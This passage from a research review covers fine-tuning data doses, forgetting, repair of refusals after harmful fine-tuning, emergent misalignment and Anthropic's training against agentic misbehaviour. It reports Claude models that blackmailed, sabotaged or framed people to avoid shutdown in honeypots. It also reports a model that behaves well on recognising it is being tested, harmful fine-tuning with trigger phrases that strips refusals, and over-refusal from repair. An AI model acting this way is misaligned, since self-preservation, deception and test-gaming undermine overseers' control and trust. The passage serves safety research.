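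In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, published in November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argued that much of the reported gap in forgetting between SFT and RL came from the settings used for SFT. In one tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but kept scores on the old tasks 9.27 points higher. They also reran the case in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting from SFT. With new settings, SFT matched RL's gain with essentially no forgetting.

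The main comparison was with self-distillation, an on-policy method related to SFT. The model writes an answer, and a copy of the model that has seen the reference answer guides each token. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after two passes, with settings chosen to maximise the gain minus the loss.

| New task | SFT: gain / loss on old skills | Self-distillation: gain / loss on old skills |
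|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

Choosing the science settings by new-task score alone would have raised SFT's new-task score by another 2.2 points but lowered its score on old skills by another 7.1. On the bar exam, SFT still caused more forgetting than on-policy training after careful tuning. On-policy training therefore seems to keep an advantage on some tasks, but a smaller one than the earlier papers reported.

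Joshi and colleagues doubt that fewer training passes would have prevented the severe forgetting, because the damage began early in those runs. Most of the loss was on tests where the model writes out an answer, including code, mathematics and both safety tests. Multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable, so the flat multiple-choice results in the Bianchi experiment are weak evidence that little was forgotten.

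KL divergence has also proved a less reliable predictor of forgetting than it first appeared, so developers still have to test old skills directly. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each comparison had only six runs. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model kept more of its old skill than the SFT model despite diverging further.

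### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Dan Biderman and others reported in 2024 that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues traced this result to the learning rate. The earlier comparison had used only the rate that gave each method its best score on the new task. Liu and colleagues tried a range of rates and saved versions throughout training. For every LoRA version of a small GPT-2 model, they found a fully fine-tuned version that learned at least as much and forgot less. Full fine-tuning also gave the better trade-off when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on mathematics. This held when they used the pretraining optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).

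LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot about the same amount when the learning rate, batch size and number of passes were held constant. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model new facts from several question sets. On one general-knowledge set, both methods gained 168 correct answers, while LoRA lost 176 previously correct answers and full fine-tuning lost 188. On medical questions, LoRA lost slightly more, 286 against 264. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more, but they used one small learning rate for both methods, which may have suited full fine-tuning better.

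LoRA does compare well with its closest alternatives. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) tested it against five other methods that train a small number of weights, and LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's safety experiments, LoRA preserved reasoning far better than full fine-tuning, though Liu and colleagues' results suggest that gentler full fine-tuning might have done as well.

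### How far the laws apply to alignment data

Neither forgetting law was fitted to alignment data, and many alignment datasets are smaller than the range the laws cover. Kalajdzievski left out the first 50 updates, so his formula starts at 1,600 examples. The smallest dataset behind the replay law had 300,000 tokens. A thousand refusals of 100 tokens each would total a third of that, and the ten refusals that removed most of s1.1-7B's harmful answers would total far less.

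Extending the curves down to such doses is risky because forgetting may start differently from how it continues. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) presents a theory in which fine-tuning on unrelated tasks weakens safety, with early damage growing with at least the fourth power of training time. Doubling the training would then multiply the damage by about sixteen or more. Kalajdzievski's curve flattens over the range he measured, but both results could be right if they describe different stages of training.

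The replay law also counts only unique tokens and assumes that training stops when held-out error is lowest, whereas safety training often makes five or ten passes over a small dataset. Both laws measure how well a model predicts general text, which might barely change even if the model stops solving mathematics problems or starts refusing them.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on preference data in *CapTrack*. They trained seven chat models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on mixtures of general and specialist data. SFT on 60,000 examples caused more forgetting than preference tuning on 126,000 pairs, so the number of examples is a poor guide to forgetting when the methods differ. Preference tuning after SFT recovered some of what the models had lost. Ordinary tests also missed some of the damage. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model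 scored slightly higher on knowledge and instruction following, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing alignment data on its own. They sorted pairs of answers from human preference datasets into groups by how strongly the original model favoured one answer over the other, then trained on each group separately. Training on the group with the weakest preferences lowered general capability by 0.08 points, and training on the fourth group lowered it by 0.84. Both improved alignment by 3.33 points. Sorting the pairs by the difference in length between the two answers gave a similar result, with two groups losing 0.38 and 1.35 points of capability while each gained 3.20 points in alignment.

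This departs from Kalajdzievski's linear relationship, in which equal gains bring equal forgetting. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a model that strongly favours the worse answer in a pair needs large changes to its weights, while one that already favours the better answer learns little from the pair, but its weights change anyway. They compared kinds of example, not amounts, so the experiment doesn't show how forgetting grows with the amount of alignment data. It does suggest that a developer can reduce forgetting by choosing different pairs, without settling for less alignment.

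## Repairing a model after harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Some customers of fine-tuning services cause this deliberately, by uploading harmful requests with answers that comply, and others cause it accidentally, with harmless task data. The provider then has to restore the refusals without undoing what the customer legitimately wanted the model to learn. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) did this with a single training example.

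### One refusal, repeated ten times

Three chat models were first fine-tuned on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Each damaged model was then trained for ten passes on a single refusal, in which a user asks how to bypass a system's security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences. A search algorithm had chosen this example from a pool of refusals, favouring those that would restore the original model's handling of harmful requests without changing the damaged model's answers on the customer's task.

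The table shows the share of 330 harmful requests that each model answered after fine-tuning and then after repair. The original rates were 1.5% for Llama 3, 23.6% for Mistral and 12.1% for Qwen.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4% → 0.0% | 100% → 17.0% | 100% → 10.6% |
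| Mathematics only | 7.6% → 0.0% | 29.4% → 16.4% | 14.5% → 9.1% |
| Mathematics and 100 harmful examples | 93.6% → 0.0% | 97.0% → 17.3% | 96.4% → 10.0% |

Repair returned every model to roughly its original rate or somewhat below, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by at most 0.3 points. Repair also worked when the harmful training had planted a trigger phrase. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 96.4% to zero with ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

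Models fine-tuned on 1,000 harmful examples were no harder to repair than models fine-tuned on 100. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the first 100 examples had already made the models answer nearly everything, so the other 900 could do little more damage.

Zhang and colleagues also tried larger numbers of refusals on models trained on database queries and 100 harmful examples. The extra refusals hardly improved safety and noticeably reduced accuracy on the queries, so they recommend using just one refusal. But every run made ten passes over its refusals, so larger sets also meant more training without any database queries to maintain that skill. Mixing in some queries might have prevented the drop in accuracy.

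The choice of refusal examples mattered more than their number. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B answered 95.2% of the harmful requests. Training it to refuse a vague request, such as how to do something harmful or illegal, reduced this to between 0% and 0.3%. A refusal about malware reduced it to 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice to 15.2%. Even the least effective example removed more than four-fifths of the harmful answers, most of them on topics it didn't mention.

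### Why one example can be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain this through the gradient of the refusal. For one of the model's weight matrices, the gradient is itself a matrix G. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits it into simple pieces:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece changes the weight matrix in a single direction, and the numbers σ give the sizes of the pieces, largest first. The share of the gradient in the first k pieces is

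(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The gradient is low-rank, meaning that a few components account for most of it. The first 20 account for 86% of the gradient in Llama 2, 92% in Llama 3 and 95% in Qwen, although a matrix of this size could have thousands.

The gradients of three general refusals overlapped with the average gradient of the whole pool by between 0.75 and 0.94, on a scale from 0 (no shared directions) to 1 (the same directions). Different refusals therefore push the weights in much the same directions, so one can substitute for many. The main directions are also nearly opposite to those of harmful training, so moving along them reverses the damage.

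To test this, they changed the weights directly instead of training:

W′ = W − αη·(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ)

Here η is the learning rate and α sets the strength of the correction. Twenty pieces were enough to restore the original level of safety.

The low rank on its own is weak evidence. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, one per token, so a 50-token example can't produce a gradient of rank above 50, whatever it teaches. Refusals also share stock phrases, which may explain part of their overlap. Comparing them with unrelated examples of the same length would show how much of the pattern is specific to safety. The direct edit is better evidence because it shows that changing a few directions is enough to change the behaviour.

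The paper also proves a limit on the number of training steps. Under its assumptions, the number needed to bring the error on the refusal within ε of its minimum grows in proportion to

r · (ℓ/μ) · log(initial excess error / ε)

The effective rank r is roughly the number of directions in which the error curves sharply, ℓ is the largest curvature, and μ describes how steep the slope remains near the minimum. The formula doesn't include the number of weights. However, the proof only concerns how quickly a model learns this one refusal, so it doesn't show that the model will then refuse other harmful requests.

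The amount of data needed to repair a model probably depends on what the model learned earlier. A chat model has already been trained to recognise many kinds of harmful request, and a short round of harmful fine-tuning may change how it responds to them without removing that ability. If so, repair only has to change the response back. A model that never learned to refuse also needs examples that teach it which requests to refuse.

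Mistral's results fit this explanation. The model answered 23.6% of harmful requests before the harmful fine-tuning and 16.4% after repair, so the single refusal example mostly restored its original, imperfect refusal behavior. By contrast, LLaMA 7B started as a base model, and 100 refusal examples in the Bianchi recipe left it far less safe than 1,000 did, although the general data in that recipe may also have diluted their effect.

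Repair doesn't restore the original answers exactly, though. In the paper's sample response to a dangerous request, the repaired Llama model briefly refuses and tells the user to follow safety guidelines, much like the training example. The original model had explained the danger and the legal consequences.

### The missing test for over-refusal

Zhang and colleagues report that repair doesn't make the model less useful, but they didn't run an over-refusal benchmark. The closest evidence is in an appendix, where they varied the strength α of the direct weight edit. Below about 0.8, the model still gave too many harmful answers. Above 1.2, it refused so many harmless requests that its performance on the customer's task fell rapidly. The directions used for repair can therefore also cause over-refusal, and the range of α that avoids both problems is fairly narrow.

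The usefulness tests covered database queries, school mathematics, dialogue summaries and general knowledge. Few of those prompts resemble harmful requests, so the tests would detect little over-refusal. Xie and colleagues' reasoning model stopped answering about half of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones after training on only ten short refusals, so the models repaired with one refusal need to be tested on such prompts too.

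### When bad training spreads

Fine-tuning can make a model behave badly on harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, with answers that contained insecure code and didn't warn the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and his co-authors named this effect emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not show it.

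Researchers usually measure misalignment by asking the model open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and having a second model judge the answers. The result depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original study found a rate of 20% on eight questions selected for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on thirteen datasets and found that a single rate captures the overall amount of misalignment fairly well but can hide which behaviours changed. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the effect of dose is clearest within a single study.

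### How much bad data it takes

OpenAI researchers varied the share of bad data while holding the total at 6,000 examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found mild misalignment in GPT-4o when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. With code, it took 75% insecure answers. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, used the same model and the same total but found a higher threshold. In finance, health and law, misalignment became noticeable only above 75% incorrect data, and mixing correct and incorrect code had no effect at all. (Their conclusion warns of a dramatic loss of safety at 10%, which contradicts these results.)

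Such thresholds may partly depend on how misalignment is tested. Wang and colleagues also monitored an internal feature, a pattern of activity they had linked to misaligned answers. The feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero.

Dubiński and colleagues also found hidden effects in the models' answers. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat and asked the usual questions both normally and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data.

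| Model and question format | 20% insecure code | 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, normal | under 0.4% | under 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, Python string | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, normal | under 2.1% | under 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1, Python string | 31.2% | 43.3% |

With normal questions, misalignment stayed close to zero regardless of the share of insecure code. With the Python format, a 20% share produced most of the misalignment found at 90%, and some misalignment remained even when insecure code was only 5% of the data. The helpful chat had evidently taught the models to behave well in ordinary conversation but left the bad behaviour in place elsewhere. The paper calls this conditional misalignment.

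GPT-4o showed the same pattern after training on a dataset of recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. It gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when the question about boredom on a road trip was changed to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) varied the number of bad examples instead of their share, training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on up to 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The full set made about 45% of the model's answers misaligned. A random 5% (295 examples) had at least as much effect, while 1% had little. Training used each example only once, so the 1% run had about four updates, all while the learning rate was still rising to its full value. When the examples were repeated to match the number of updates in a full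 run, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment. The saturation point therefore depends on the amount of training as well as the number of examples.

The damage also depends on which examples the model sees. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by comparing its gradient with the gradient that makes misaligned answers more likely. Training on 5% of the data produced a misalignment rate of about 20% with some selections and up to 60% with others. Removing the most influential fifth of the full set lowered the rate from 45% to 40%, but removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. All of these examples were bad advice, so the number of bad examples predicts the damage poorly.

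Extra passes over the data seem to add little in some settings. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) measured misalignment in a Llama model trained on answers from misaligned teacher models. Under SFT, the average misalignment rate was 31.9% after one pass and 33.5% after three.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models for a single pass over 5,400 examples of insecure code and tested saved versions along the way. Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and three others did so in one. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the last saved version without it came after 8 to 36 of the 40 training steps, or roughly 1,000 to 4,600 examples. By then the models had learned 93% of the coding behaviour on average, though only 75% in one run. Stopping early can therefore avoid misalignment without extra data.

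Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues are less optimistic in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). In most of their experiments, misalignment rose roughly with the logarithm of the fall in training loss, and changing the learning-rate schedule did not produce a model that fitted the narrow data equally well with much less misalignment. Both findings could be right, because a model may write insecure code in nearly every test before its training loss has stopped falling. A developer who only needs that skill could then stop training before most of the misalignment appears.

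### Reversing the spread with about 120 examples

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a GPT-4o model misaligned by training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They fine-tuned it on secure code, four examples per step. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that misalignment reached 0% after 30 steps, or 120 examples. The full paper gives 35 steps, with one ambiguous answer left. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment after 35 steps.

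Their explanation resembles the low-rank account. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so training on such code strengthens the internal features behind that character, which also affect answers on other subjects. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the damaged models reduced them. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found other features that harmful training had weakened. Strengthening some of these also realigned the models. If a few shared features control much of the bad behaviour, correct examples on almost any subject might reset them.

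This explains the spread better than it explains the original fault. After repair, the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one trained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original domain reverse the harmful training more fully, while examples from another domain mainly suppress its spread. On a wider set of tests, some misaligned behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The researchers also warn that their results don't show light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment.

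Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a flaw in a similar experiment of their own. They made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, and about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to repair it. The repaired model stayed aligned when they trained it on the risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again, so the lasting protection had come from the difference in length. The effect of length on the speed of repair is less clear. According to the abstract, rapid realignment largely disappeared, but the results section still describes realignment soon after the switch to safe data.

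Repair can also leave conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After 10,000 examples, about 0.1% of its answers to the normal questions were misaligned, compared with 0.41% when the questions asked for a Python string. That is around ten answers in 2,400, mostly to two of the eight questions. The remaining misalignment is small, but the original model showed none, and a developer who tested only the normal questions would have missed most of it.

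Repair was much less complete in a model that acts on both images and text. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to repair such a model without knowing which subject the harmful data had covered. Fine-tuning on harmless examples lowered its average misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8.

None of these experiments shows that one refusal would reverse emergent misalignment. *Safety at One Shot* tested whether models refuse harmful requests, while these tests of emergent misalignment check for malicious answers to harmless ones. The two behaviors can change separately, and Rao and colleagues found no strong effect when they tested their misaligned models on StrongReject's prohibited requests.

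### Preventing the spread during training

A developer might prefer to prevent the problem by adding good examples to the training that causes it. This is harder than repair. During repair, the bad data has gone, so every update can move the model towards good behaviour. During prevention, the model trains on both at once, and the developer minimises

L = L_task + λ·L_good

L_task is the error on the narrow data, L_good is the error on the good examples, and λ sets their relative weight. A model can reduce both errors by behaving well on requests that resemble the good examples and badly on many others. The developer can't simply reverse the effects of the narrow data, because the model is also supposed to learn it. Unlike insecure code, some narrow data is useful despite its side effects. Documents about how models cheat, for example, might help a model with safety research while also making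 it more likely to cheat.

Clarke (2025), in *Containing Spillover with Minimal Supervision*, calls the problem spillover, the effect of training in one context on a model's predictions in many others. Fine-tuning on a limited amount of alignment data did not prevent it. Several other methods worked better, including some that restrict how far the model can change.

Researchers studying selective generalization, which aims to teach a model the useful part of a dataset without its side effects, reached the same conclusion. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, as a stand-in for a skill a developer wants, and mixed in about 300 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Misalignment still spread beyond medicine. Giving the 300 examples enough weight to stop the spread also made the model learn the medical task less well.

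Penalising any change in the model's predictions on the same 300 examples, measured by KL divergence from the original model, gave a better trade-off than training the model to reproduce the answers. Marek and colleagues had found a similar difference with replay. The quality of the chat data may also have contributed. The answers came from a different source, and some were better than a rejected alternative but not good in themselves. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment with answers written by the original model.

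In a second experiment, the subject of the good examples mattered. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model improved at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers about divisors, capital cities and medicine. It kept accepting wrong divisors when its training included examples of the assistant correcting false claims about capital cities, and stopped only when the corrections were about divisors. In OpenAI's repair experiment, by contrast, health advice had almost completely removed misalignment caused by code.

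*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that the KL penalty stopped a model from learning three of the four levels of a harmless task, whereas mixing in good data did not interfere. Each score comes from a single run. According to Paulo and colleagues' summary of that paper, no method fully preserved the narrow behaviour while preventing misalignment from spreading. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) instead limits how much training can change selected internal features. This worked for one pass over the data, but misalignment returned with longer training.

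How well mixing works may depend on how easily the model can distinguish the harmful data from the benign data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated chat to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly, and only in some cases. Yet in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, helpful chat almost eliminated misalignment on normal questions even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The model may have learned to confine the bad behaviour to code-like requests, which would not be possible with bad advice because it looks like ordinary conversation. This would also explain why the code mixture looked safe until the researchers changed the format of the questions.

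A rough comparison of two studies suggests that safety data is more effective after fine-tuning than during it. In *Safety at One Shot*, training Llama 2 on database queries raised its rate of harmful answers from zero to 15.4%. With Lisa, a method that adds safety data during fine-tuning, the rate still rose to 12.0%, while training on one refusal example afterwards brought it back to zero. Pham and colleagues needed hundreds of safety examples during ordinary fine-tuning to keep most of a similar model's refusals.

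In the other comparison, Dubiński and colleagues used the same insecure code and source of chat data for both approaches. When they mixed four chat examples with every insecure one, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers in the Python format were misaligned. The rate was 0.41% when they trained on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 chat examples, which was fewer than two for every insecure one. Forgetting of the bad data may have helped, but the model can also forget the repair if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data again.

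## Training Claude on cases like the test and on cases unlike it

Harmful fine-tuning caused the faults in the repair experiments, so a few good examples could partly reverse it. In simulated workplaces, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed or framed people to protect its own goals, a fault that nobody had deliberately trained into it. Kutasov and colleagues tried to remove this fault with several kinds of chat data, and the content of the responses mattered much more than the amount.

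### Three honeypots and a gap in training

The oldest of their three honeypots comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The model works as an assistant at a fictional company and learns that it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. The other two honeypots test whether a model will sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. In all three, the model has tools and can act without asking anyone.

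Anthropic pretrained Claude Sonnet 4 before publishing the blackmail study, so the model could not have learned about the scenario from the web. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests, but its rate varied widely. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports a rate of over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4 on 50 of the research-sabotage prompts.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehaviour to a gap in the model's training, since nearly all of its alignment data consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When they ran a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller Claude model, misbehaviour on the honeypots fell only slightly and levelled off early, so more of the same data would probably not have fixed the problem.

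### Good actions and good reasons

The researchers first trained on close copies of the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival system. The model responded to each one, and a second model discarded every transcript in which the first had chosen the unethical option. SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens, lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in RL worked even less well.

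They then kept the same kind of scenario but added a paragraph about values to the model's instructions while it wrote the responses, and removed that paragraph before training. It worked best when they told the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and argue against unjust rules, but leave final decisions to humans. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

The assistants in two sample responses both behave well, but only the response written with the extra paragraph explains in detail why. In the response written without it, an assistant that inspects damaged boats has a chance to sabotage a competitor. It discusses the competitor's safety record at length and rules out sabotage in a couple of sentences. In the response written with the paragraph, an assistant has a chance to falsify the performance data that will decide its future. It lists its obligations,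 calls the act falsification, and plans to object openly to how the company is judging it.

| Training data | Tokens | Average misbehaviour on the three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
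| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The amount of data can't explain the drop from 15% to 3%. The sets were about the same size, and when the researchers cut every set to exactly 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the comparisons, the results were similar. They conclude that a model learns more from examples that give admirable reasons for an action than from the action alone. (These reasons were part of the visible response, because the training data had no separate hidden reasoning.)

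Another possible explanation is that training on the unaltered responses changed little because they came from the model itself, which already behaved well in most of the tests. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that refusals worked better when paired with prompts the model had answered unsafely. The extra paragraph produced responses that the model would seldom have written without it, which may be partly why they had a larger effect. Training on equally unusual responses without ethical reasoning would distinguish between the two explanations. The 3% figure is also slightly optimistic because it comes from the best of several paragraphs.

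*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a related failure of filtering in Llama 3.3 70B. Training on synthetic tool-use transcripts made the model more likely to leak information in one of Anthropic's scenarios, and removing the harmful actions from the transcripts made no meaningful difference. The rest of a transcript can evidently influence a model even when its actions are harmless.

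### What two points say about the curve

Tripling the data with ethical reasoning, from about 29 million to 85 million tokens, cut the misbehaviour rate from about 3% to about 1%. If the rate follows a power law with a floor of zero, the slope on a graph with logarithmic axes is

ln(1/3) / ln(85/29) ≈ −1.02

The response curve's exponent, b, is about 1, so doubling the data would halve the misbehaviour. This is an unusually good return compared with the rerun of the Bianchi experiment, where LLaMA 7B's harmful answers fell with an exponent of about 0.76.

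However, a power law with a zero floor has two adjustable constants, so it will fit any two points of this kind exactly, and the fit is no evidence that the law is right. Rounding alone leaves the slope, b, very uncertain. A reported 3% could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, and 1% anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so b could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8. Reaching 0.1% would then take between 200 million and 25 billion tokens.

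The lowest rate that more data could reach is just as uncertain. Kutasov and colleagues expect more data to lower the rate further, but a curve that drops steeply and then levels off near 1% would fit the same two results. The power law also fails at small doses. Extended backwards, it reaches the untrained model's 22% at about 4 million tokens, which would mean that the first 4 million had no effect. Choosing between these curves would require testing several more doses, with repeated training runs at each.

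### Advice for users facing dilemmas

The most surprising result, in the last row of the table, is that three million tokens of the difficult-advice dataset worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, a 28-fold reduction in data. In the difficult-advice dataset, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks the assistant what to do. The assistant has no decision of its own to make and no tools to use.

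In a randomly chosen example, an engineer who protects a power grid from cyberattacks wants to relax a rule that automated defences must wait for human approval before they affect more than 10% of the network's capacity. Recent attacks have moved faster than the approvals. Claude declines to recommend a new limit. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests allowing immediate action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse. It also points out that the company could speed up the approvals instead.

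Kutasov and colleagues made the dataset in six steps, using Claude Sonnet 4 itself:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into short sections.
2. Write scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Draft a prompt for each scenario.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt.
5. Generate a response, with extra instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to follow that section as closely as possible.

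They then left out individual steps. Without the prompt revision in step 4, the misbehaviour rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's 1%. Without the final rewrite in step 6, it was 19%, barely better than no training. The researchers describe this as a 19-fold difference, but that ratio is sensitive to rounding in the 1% figure. Leaving out the rewrite lost 18 of the 21 percentage points of improvement.

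It is puzzling that the rewrite mattered so much, because the responses from step 5 were already written with extra instructions, and similar instructions had been enough to reach 3% when the training scenarios resembled the test. One possible reason is that a response to one of those scenarios demonstrates the right action even if it explains it poorly, whereas a response to a user's dilemma can help only through its reasoning. If that reasoning is weak, the model has little to apply elsewhere.

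The result also shows that a model can produce training data that improves its own behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 needed to see the constitution and revise its responses, but training on those responses then corrected its behavior without using responses from a better-behaved model.

The advice was closer to the test than its format suggests. According to the appendix, the researchers first gave Claude a summary of the fault that worried them, which was Claude's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude then chose the relevant principles from the constitution and built scenarios around them. The power-grid example is about human control over automated systems, which a model also threatens when it resists shutdown. The experiment therefore shows that a fix can transfer from giving advice to taking actions, but it doesn't show that general ethical advice would have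 worked equally well.

Kutasov and colleagues report results for only one amount of the advice data, so how the effect changes with the amount is unknown. A tenth of the data might have been enough. The 28-fold saving counts only training tokens and leaves out the work of drafting and rewriting each example.

### Unused tools in reinforcement learning

An easier change, which needed no new harmful requests, also helped in RL. Kutasov and colleagues started from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4, which had already had some supervised training, and compared several sets of RL environments. In the simplest set, a user made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak, with short instructions from the developer or none. The other sets kept the same user requests but added descriptions of tools and more varied, complicated instructions. Some of these instructions described a situation where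 helping with the harmful request was supposedly acceptable.

The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present. Even so, mixing these environments with the simple ones made the honeypot scores improve faster. The results section describes the increase in speed as small but significant, which is safer to rely on than the claim in the post's introduction that this training substantially reduced misbehaviour.

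The researchers attribute the gain to diversity. But tools and long instructions are also typical of the honeypots, so the altered environments were both more varied and more like the test. Dubiński and colleagues had found that bad behaviour can depend on the format of a prompt, and good behaviour may too. If a model has seen refusals only in plain chats, adding tools could teach it that the same standards apply elsewhere. The advice data worked without tool descriptions, though, so they aren't essential. The post reports only the combined effect of the tools and the new instructions, so their separate contributions are unclear.

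### Results beyond the honeypots

A low rate on three honeypots is useful only if it predicts behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic checks this with an automated alignment assessment. One model invents situations, plays the user and simulates the tools, while a second model responds. A grader then scores the conversations for faults such as deceiving users, flattery, helping with misuse and inappropriate self-preservation. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a later version of the assessment that scored 830 conversations on 18 measures.

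Training on scenarios resembling the honeypots did not improve the results of this broader assessment, even with 85 million tokens. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall misbehaviour score of the experimental models, and it did as well on the honeypots as the model trained on the larger dataset.

Anthropic used the honeypot-like scenarios to train only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the three honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 prompts. The large number of prompts makes the estimate very precise for those scenarios, but it adds little evidence about unfamiliar situations because many of the prompts were variations on the same few stories.

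Kutasov and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. That agrees with the experiments, but the two models differ in size and in much of their other training. Sonnet 4.5 also did much better than its predecessors across the automated assessment, presumably because Anthropic had changed other parts of the training too. Comparing released models can't show how much the honeypot data contributed to either difference.

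They consider training on cases like the test sensible for a narrow fault, such as vulnerability to one particular jailbreak. They object to it here because blackmail in a test scenario is probably a symptom of a broader problem, which such training could hide.

### When the model recognises the test

Training on cases close to a test can also spoil the test by making it easier to recognise. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on 100 scenarios very similar to those in its training data. It took no misaligned actions, but in over 80% of its responses it wrote that it might be in a test. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

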